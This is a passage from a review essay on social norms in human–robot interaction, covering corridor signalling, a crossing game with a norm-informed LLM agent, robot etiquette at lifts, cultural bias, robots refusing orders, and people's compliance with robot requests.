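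The researchers had expected signalling to help distracted people more, but distracted participants' scores for competence and discomfort no longer differed significantly between the three robots. Conflicts still ended much earlier with signalling, at 2.35 s before closest approach with Social Momentum and 1.78 s with the adaptive side, compared with 0.81 s with no signal. People also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signal.

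Social Momentum's advantage over no signal was 1.54 s for distracted people and 1.35 s for attentive ones, so distraction didn't remove it. This is surprising if the benefit came from people working out the robot's intent, because the model predicts that inattentive people will learn less from the same movement. Perhaps the listening task left distracted people enough attention to notice a robot veering aside. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to motion at the edge of their vision without consciously interpreting it. Or the robot may have helped mainly by making room, which doesn't depend on people noticing.

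Whatever the explanation, relying on questionnaires alone would have been misleading. A designer who only asked distracted people for their opinions would have concluded that signalling was not worth the effort. People met the robot one at a time, and it moved slowly, which may have let them concentrate on their phones without much risk. Someone hurrying through an airport with a suitcase may respond differently.

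### A game about who goes first

The hallway studies compare ways for a robot to signal which side it will take. When a person and a vehicle meet at a crossing, they have to settle who should go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and whether software can learn from them in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*.

Ninety-six people played a simple computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their paths cross, and each player can only speed up, slow down or keep going. Players start with 50 points and lose some for every moment they change speed. Whoever crosses first gets 50 more. After a collision, the pedestrian's score is −150 and the vehicle's is −100. A round lasts about six seconds, and the researchers recorded 3,456 rounds in which both players were human.

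They then compared rounds with high and low combined scores, and identified three principles that successful pairs followed.

**Outcome predictability** means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. The researchers trained a neural network on the recorded games to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes from the last second of play: the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. Game entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is:

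h = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum is over the three outcomes. If all three are equally likely, h is 1.58 bits, the maximum. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, h is 0.57 bits. In the best rounds h fell quickly, but in rounds that ended in a collision it stayed high until late. The cumulative entropy is h added up over the whole round. Yang and colleagues found that a value of about 5.27 separated the best rounds from the rest.

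Value alignment means that one player presses ahead while the other gives way. The researchers used the players' speeds to estimate how much weight each gave to the other's progress, and expressed it as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good rounds, the two angles added up to about 90°. A sum well below that meant both players were rushing, and a sum well above it meant both were holding back.

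**Advantage awareness** means that players recognise who is better placed to go first. A player who started closer to the crossing or at a higher speed usually went first. When the starting positions were even, the vehicle tended to go first, perhaps because a collision would harm it less.

Game entropy is a neural network's uncertainty about the outcome, so it is only a stand-in for what the players themselves could foresee. The software also flattens the network's probabilities to smooth out sudden changes, which raises the entropy. The 5.27 threshold is therefore useful for comparing rounds of this game but has no meaning for a robot in a corridor. Low entropy also isn't always good, because entropy is close to zero when two players are certain to collide.

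### The agent that beat human pairs

Yang and colleagues wrote the three principles into instructions for language models, along with running figures for the entropy and the angles. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small, fast network to imitate the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then had 24 new people play against the network without knowing it was software.

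Together, the norm-informed agent and its human partner scored 43% higher than two people playing each other, and nearly four times as high as when the agent's instructions described only the game. The person got most of the benefit, with human partners averaging a reported 68 points and the agent about 52, compared with about 42 for each player in human pairs.

Much of this gain came from caution. A version of the agent instructed to put avoiding a collision ahead of going first scored about 28% more with its partners than human pairs did. The norm-informed agent beat this cautious version by 12%, which is a fairer measure of what the principles added.

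The human pairs are also a weak standard. Players were paid according to how their own total points ranked, so they had little reason to care how many points their partner got. Two people with a shared reward might have done much better. The paper's title refers to learning norms, but the researchers found the principles themselves and wrote them down for the agent. Networks that imitated the human players did worse, including one that imitated only the best rounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that this network had no examples of how to recover when a round started badly.

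The clearest evidence that norms help comes from a test in which two copies of the same agent played each other. Agents without advantage awareness scored lower than agents with it. Identical agents in the same situation tend to act alike, so both go or both wait. A rule about who has the advantage gives them different roles, and each agent can predict the other's intent much more easily when both already agree on who should go first.

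Players, though, see two pictures moving along fixed lines on a screen. They can't step aside, make eye contact or wave someone through, and nobody gets hurt in a collision. They also know both players' goals and the exact scoring rules, whereas a pedestrian doesn't know what a delivery robot's software is designed to achieve. Yang and colleagues didn't ask the players to predict the agent's next move or to say how predictable it seemed. The game shows that agents can coordinate better when they follow explicit principles, but not that people would find a robot with those principles easier to predict.

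### When a norm helps

A robot is easier to predict when it follows a norm that settles what people are unsure about. "Keep right" does this in a corridor, and "whoever is closer goes first" does it at a crossing, because both rules give each party something different and definite to do. Many other norms are too vague. For example, if a robot and a pedestrian both follow a rule to give way, they can end up waiting for each other, like the overly altruistic pairs in the game. The airport robot that stopped in front of a mother and child may also have been giving way, but its motion didn't make that clear.

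People must also expect the robot to follow the norm. A robot that keeps right among people who keep left will mislead those who expect it to share their convention. A robot that follows the local convention only some of the time will also mislead them, and it could be worse than one that people treat as an obstacle, because it gives them false confidence.

Some norms have little to do with prediction. Leaving more room around people may make them more comfortable, but it doesn't show them which way the robot will turn next. A robot that swerves widely around everyone could even be harder to follow, as the dot on its roundabout path was. A robot can also help people coordinate with it without following the norm. The robot that signalled a random side ended up on the unusual side about half the time, but its early signal still made encounters smoother than no signal did.

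In a corridor, the evidence favours a robot that moves towards the usual side while still several metres from the person, but gives up that side if the person is already heading for it. Following the convention would help people who aren't looking at the robot, and moving early would let anyone watching see which side it is taking. Once the robot has changed sides, it should probably stay there, because if it and the person keep adapting to each other, both can end up swaying from side to side.

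## Whose norms should a robot follow, and when should it break them?

Keeping to the usual side of a corridor is an easy norm to give a robot, because it makes as much sense for a robot as for a pedestrian. Other norms are harder to apply to robots. A person who reaches a lift first can normally get in first, but it isn't obvious that a parcel robot should do the same if that leaves someone with heavy shopping waiting for the next one.

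### Human norms or robot norms

The main argument for human norms is that people already know them. An airport passenger may meet a cleaning robot for only ten seconds, with no training in how it behaves, and needs none if the robot follows the passenger's own norms. Everyone, including children and tourists, would have to learn norms made specially for robots, and each manufacturer might teach different ones.

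*Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* argues that social robots should behave similarly to humans, because norms are the core of human interaction. It holds that people use norms to adjust to one another's attention, intentions and emotions from moment to moment, and that a robot with its own fixed rules could not take part.

The argument for robot-specific norms is that people developed their manners for human bodies and interests, so some of those manners will be pointless for a machine. A robot may be too wide to share a lift, it can't nod to let someone go first, and it doesn't get tired of standing.

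A robot with human manners can also mislead people about what it understands. In *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, Colombino, Gallo and colleagues warn of an "illusion of social competence". Someone who sees a robot queue correctly may assume that it will also understand a glance or a wave. The researchers would rather give robots simple, direct behaviour that doesn't lead people to expect more.

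A robot can follow a human norm without imitating a human. In *Equanimity in HRI*, a set of guidelines for household robots, Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026) endorse the principle that machines shouldn't act like humans, but they also want robots to respect social norms, for example by letting passengers out of a lift before going in.

*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023) summarises a panel discussion and an interactive session in which researchers asked one another whose norms a robot should follow and when it should break them. They also discussed whether designers can program norms or robots must learn them from people. Because earlier experiments had each tested norms in a specific scenario, the paper also includes a survey of researchers on how they think following norms affects people's view of robots in general.

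All of this is expert opinion, not a measurement of how the public reacts. *Survey on Robot Behavior Adaptation to Human Social Norms* (Roesler, 2021) recruited respondents through an open call on a mailing list, so people who already thought the subject important were probably the most likely to reply. The survey is more useful for identifying where specialists disagree than for deciding who is right.

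### Waiting for a lift

Colombino and colleagues at NAVER LABS Europe, whose parent company runs delivery robots in its Korean offices, have tested the two positions most directly. They began by analysing about 16 hours of video from a lift lobby. People broadly followed "first come, first served", but only weakly, and they rarely formed a queue. They drifted towards the middle of the lobby, moved when a light showed which lift would come next, and renegotiated their order if the light turned out to be wrong. A robot that copied them would have to interpret posture, gaze and the lights, and would often misread them.

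In *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators*, Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues (2022) therefore designed machine-like behaviour and compared it with human-like behaviour in an online study. Participants had different expectations of robots and humans about distance and priority, and they preferred the machine-like robot. One such behaviour is waiting at the fixed spot mentioned earlier, outside the lift queue, where people found a robot less intrusive.

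Gallo, Bioche and colleagues (2023) followed this with a Wizard of Oz experiment in which people shared a lift with a physical robot, reported in *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors*. According to NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, participants valued fixed waiting spots because the robot was visible and predictable there. But the robot still needed some flexibility when the situation changed, so the laboratory now favours a mixture of the two.

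These results favour simple, machine-like behaviour over the human-like behaviour that robots can currently manage. A better imitation of a person might still work better than the machine-like behaviour. The fixed spot also partly follows human norms, since people expect each other to stand out of the way.

### Does a robot keep its place?

Robots also differ from people in their standing. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) showed 335 people an online encounter with a humanoid delivery robot at a lift too small to hold both the robot and a person. Participants first read a text that led them to expect either a submissive or an assertive robot. The robot then asked politely for priority or demanded it, and either went in first or waited for the next lift.

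People accepted the robot less when it went first or gave a command. But most let it go first if the text had prepared them for an assertive robot and it asked politely. So people's tolerance depends partly on what they have been told to expect, which weakens the argument that robots must always give way because people expect it. The effect may be smaller in a real building, where participants would actually miss the lift. And 93% of participants had no experience with robots, so their expectations may have been unusually easy to change.

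In a second study, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, asked 86 people how likely they would be to give priority to a machine in 11 written scenarios. The average likelihood was 83% for a robot already ahead of them in a food queue and 29% for an empty self-driving car competing for the same parking space. One man, asked about a delivery robot at a lift, wrote, "The robot can wait. I am a human." Another wrote that he would have no excuse for cutting in front of the robot in the food queue, because it had got there first and was collecting food for someone.

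Perhaps people apply a human norm to a robot when the norm is clear, as in a food queue, and fall back on the robot's lower status when it isn't. The comparison is imperfect because the food question asked whether people would accept the robot's place, while the other questions asked whether they would give up their own.

The likelihood of giving way also rose when people could see who would benefit. It rose by 20 points, to 49%, when the self-driving car had passengers, and by 14 points when a user was connected to a telepresence robot, which lets someone take part from a distance. An empty car may still benefit someone, such as a family it is on its way to collect. The versions with visible people always came later in the survey, so participants may have noticed the contrast and answered accordingly.

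A robot that always gives way makes its customer wait, and that customer may be disabled or ill. But if every robot is treated as its owner's equal, someone with ten robots could hold ten places in a queue, as Babel, Hock and colleagues point out. A sensible norm might be one place per customer, however many robots they send. Human queues haven't needed that rule, but it follows from the same idea of fairness.

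### Which humans?

Human norms vary between cultures. In one experiment, Chinese and American participants made decisions with a robot that gave advice either explicitly ("Choose the other one") or implicitly (for example, "The other one might be lighter"). Implicit advice influenced the Chinese participants more than the Americans. A robot that always gave advice implicitly would therefore be more persuasive in China than in the United States, even if the advice were equally good.

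Research on culture and robots is a weak basis for detailed rules. Studies use inconsistent methods, and many have too few participants to reliably detect the effects they are looking for. If the true difference between two countries is half a standard deviation, a study with 20 people from each would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. It would need about 64 from each to find one 80% of the time. Small studies that do find a difference also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample.

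Participants also tend to come from a narrow range of societies. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed diversity in human-robot interaction research in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of population psychologists have mostly sampled. Babel, Hock and colleagues recruited more widely, including participants from Portugal, South Africa, Poland and Mexico, but their sample of 86 people was too small to compare so many countries.

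Even a reliable difference between countries would be a poor guide to a particular person's norms. The MannersDB results showed that raters of the same scene often disagree. A robot in Shanghai could reasonably start by following local habits, but it should adjust its behaviour when somebody asks, and it shouldn't guess a visitor's manners from their appearance.

### Stereotypes and developers

Some of what people expect from a robot is prejudice. If hospital visitors expect a receptionist robot to sound like a woman and a security robot to sound like a man, a designer who meets both expectations may get higher ratings while reinforcing the stereotype. Babel, Welsch and colleagues base their study on expectation confirmation theory, according to which people are satisfied when a product does what they expected. If the theory is right, robots that confirm stereotypes will tend to score higher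 on satisfaction questionnaires.

Robots can also learn prejudice from behaviour. If pedestrians in the training recordings leave more space around people of one ethnic group, a robot that imitates them will do so too, even though nobody programmed it to. Descriptive norms are especially risky because they reflect what people usually do, including how they discriminate. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) proposes a framework for reducing bias in robots that learn to navigate among people.

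Developers also build in their own assumptions. *Unsocial Robots* argues that Western culture's emphasis on independence has led designers to build assistants and companions for one user at a time. The paper favours robots that help groups of people interact with one another. A robot designed to please its owner may have no rule about disturbing other people, such as waking a neighbour.

In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) study the developers of social robots. They find that the design of these robots has little clear legal involvement and relies heavily on the research community, which therefore strongly influences which norms the robots reflect.

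In *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025) list nine norms for a robot waiting for a lift, such as not blocking the buttons and not standing behind people. Some of these norms conflict; for instance, the robot shouldn't stand in front of the doors, but it should wait where it can see inside the lift. The researchers had experts mark acceptable waiting areas in 125 computer-generated lobbies, then trained a small neural network to reproduce their judgements instead of weighting the norms by hand.

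The resulting model predicts where experts think a robot should wait. Office workers might disagree, especially those who use wheelchairs or carry large boxes. The developers could easily check by having some office workers mark the same lobbies. If the two groups disagreed, the developers would still have to choose whose view should prevail, but they would know they were making that choice.

### When a norm should give way

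In Racca and colleagues' study, experts marked two maps of each lobby, one for a robot that should let others go first and one for a robot that should have priority. The robot's mission determines which map it uses. A robot carrying a sandwich can wait for the next lift, while one carrying urgent medicine may need to go first.

NAVER LABS Europe reports that in trials with a real robot, people could often tell from its position and movement whether it would give way. When it claimed priority, they wanted a clearer signal that this was justified. The laboratory tested a slow movement forward with an alert sound and a blue light. Participants thought this made the encounter faster but more aggressive, and considered it acceptable only in urgent cases. They thought it polite when the robot backed away slowly with pulsing lights to let them go first.

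A robot can also give up its priority by accident. People often took a safety pause as a deliberate courtesy and went ahead. A medical robot that stops for half a second to check its path may therefore lose its turn to use the lift.

Babel, Hock and colleagues suggest that medical delivery robots could have rights like those of emergency vehicles, which others may not obstruct. Sirens work because the law restricts who may use them, and priority for robots may need a similar restriction. If every delivery company could mark its orders as urgent, people would soon ignore the signal.

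The same problem arises at home, where Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya say that a warning about a gas leak or an electrical fault must be immediate and that users should not be able to turn it off. Users should be able to adjust less serious messages, such as a reminder about the lights, because constant alarms stop people from responding, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. A robot that interrupts for trivial reasons is rude, and it may also make its next real warning less effective.

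A planner that ranks safety above politeness will handle the gas leak correctly, but many exceptions to norms are not emergencies. Arnold and Scheutz argue that robots need to learn the "spirit of a norm", which rigid interpretation often misses. The point of not interrupting is to let people finish what they are saying. If someone on the phone is asking where their keys are, a robot that silently holds them out is technically interrupting, but the person can still finish speaking. Arnold and Scheutz think that to learn the spirit of a norm, robots will need common-sense reasoning about what the norm is for, as well as data about people's behaviour.

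### Refusing an order

A robot may also have to break one norm to keep another. People expect robots to follow orders, but some orders are wrong. If a visitor tells Ruth's reminder robot to read out her private messages, the robot has to disobey to respect Ruth's privacy.

Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* gives reasons for making robots able to refuse orders. People make mistakes, give confused instructions, don't pay attention, and sometimes try to deceive a robot for their own ends. Most of these don't involve bad intentions, so the robot shouldn't treat an unsuitable order as proof of malice.

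In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found that people considered direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language when a robot refuses a request. "I cannot read out Ruth's messages without her permission" is therefore probably better than "Hmm, maybe let's not do that". A direct refusal also leaves less doubt about whether the robot will comply. But given the different responses to implicit advice, the same wording may not work best in every country.

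A robot that refuses too readily causes trouble as well. The delivery robot that stayed in the middle of an Arizona police operation needed to obey strangers who weren't its customers. The right response depends on who gives the order and what it is for. If the robot can't tell, it can often pause and contact someone responsible. That works better when private messages are involved than when a police officer tells it to leave immediately.

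### When people obey the robot

People sometimes fail to refuse a robot's bad requests. The orange juice experiment mentioned earlier took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. According to the university's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, Maha Salem and colleagues invited 40 people there and had the robot behave either correctly or erratically before it made its odd requests.

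Twenty-seven of the 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant when the robot asked, and the robot's reliability made no clear difference. The university's conclusion that the vast majority of people will "blindly follow" a robot's requests goes too far. About a third refused to harm the plant, and the rest knew they were in a research house, so they could assume that the researchers had planned the request and would accept the consequences. They might have been less willing to pour juice on their own plants.

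*People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) quotes the researcher Paul Robinette as saying that in an emergency experiment at Georgia Tech, every volunteer followed the robot's instructions, however badly it had performed before. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

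Authority can't fully explain why people obey robots. None of the people who poured the juice gave the robot's authority as a reason. Babel, Hock and colleagues also cite a study in which a robot was more persuasive when researchers introduced it as a peer than when they gave it an authoritarian role.

Some studies in Lawrence's review found that people complied more with polite robots. If politeness increases compliance and unreliability doesn't prevent it, people may comply with a polite robot more than they should. This inference is reasonable, but neither the Hertfordshire nor the Georgia Tech experiment tested it, because both varied how well the robot performed and not how polite it was. A direct test would have polite and blunt robots perform either well or badly, then make both sensible and foolish requests. It would be worrying if people followed the polite robot's foolish requests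 more often, even after seeing it fail.

The obvious reply is that courtesy can also make people listen to good advice. A command may make people resist because they feel that it threatens their freedom, and someone who resents a robot's tone may ignore its warning about a wet floor. Suppose people follow 60% of a blunt robot's requests and 80% of a polite one's, regardless of whether the requests are right. These numbers are invented, and each robot makes 100 requests:

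| Robot | Right requests followed | Wrong requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right (90 of 100), blunt | 54 | 6 |
| Usually right, polite | 72 | 8 |
| Usually wrong (30 of 100), blunt | 18 | 42 |
| Usually wrong, polite | 24 | 56 |

When the robot that is usually right is polite, people follow 18 more of its right requests and only 2 more of its wrong ones. Politeness is therefore worth having in that robot unless following a wrong request does more than nine times as much harm as following a right one does good. When the robot that is usually wrong is polite, people follow 6 more right requests and 14 more wrong ones. That robot should make fewer requests until it is more accurate. Making it rude would be a poor solution, since people would still follow 42 of its wrong requests.

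Designers can also have the robot give a reason for its request, so that people can judge it. "Please use the stairs, because there is smoke in the lift" is as polite as "Please use the stairs", but it lets the listener look for smoke. A reason could mislead people too, if the robot had mistaken steam for smoke.

A robot can be polite and still make a clear, quick request. NAVER LABS Europe tested a delivery robot that responded to a blocked path in three steps, starting with soft beeps and subtle lights and ending with a short message on its screen. Sound combined with text worked best for getting attention and explaining the robot's request. People were more willing to step aside than to move somebody else's belongings. In a fire, a robot should skip the soft beeps, but it can still word its request politely.
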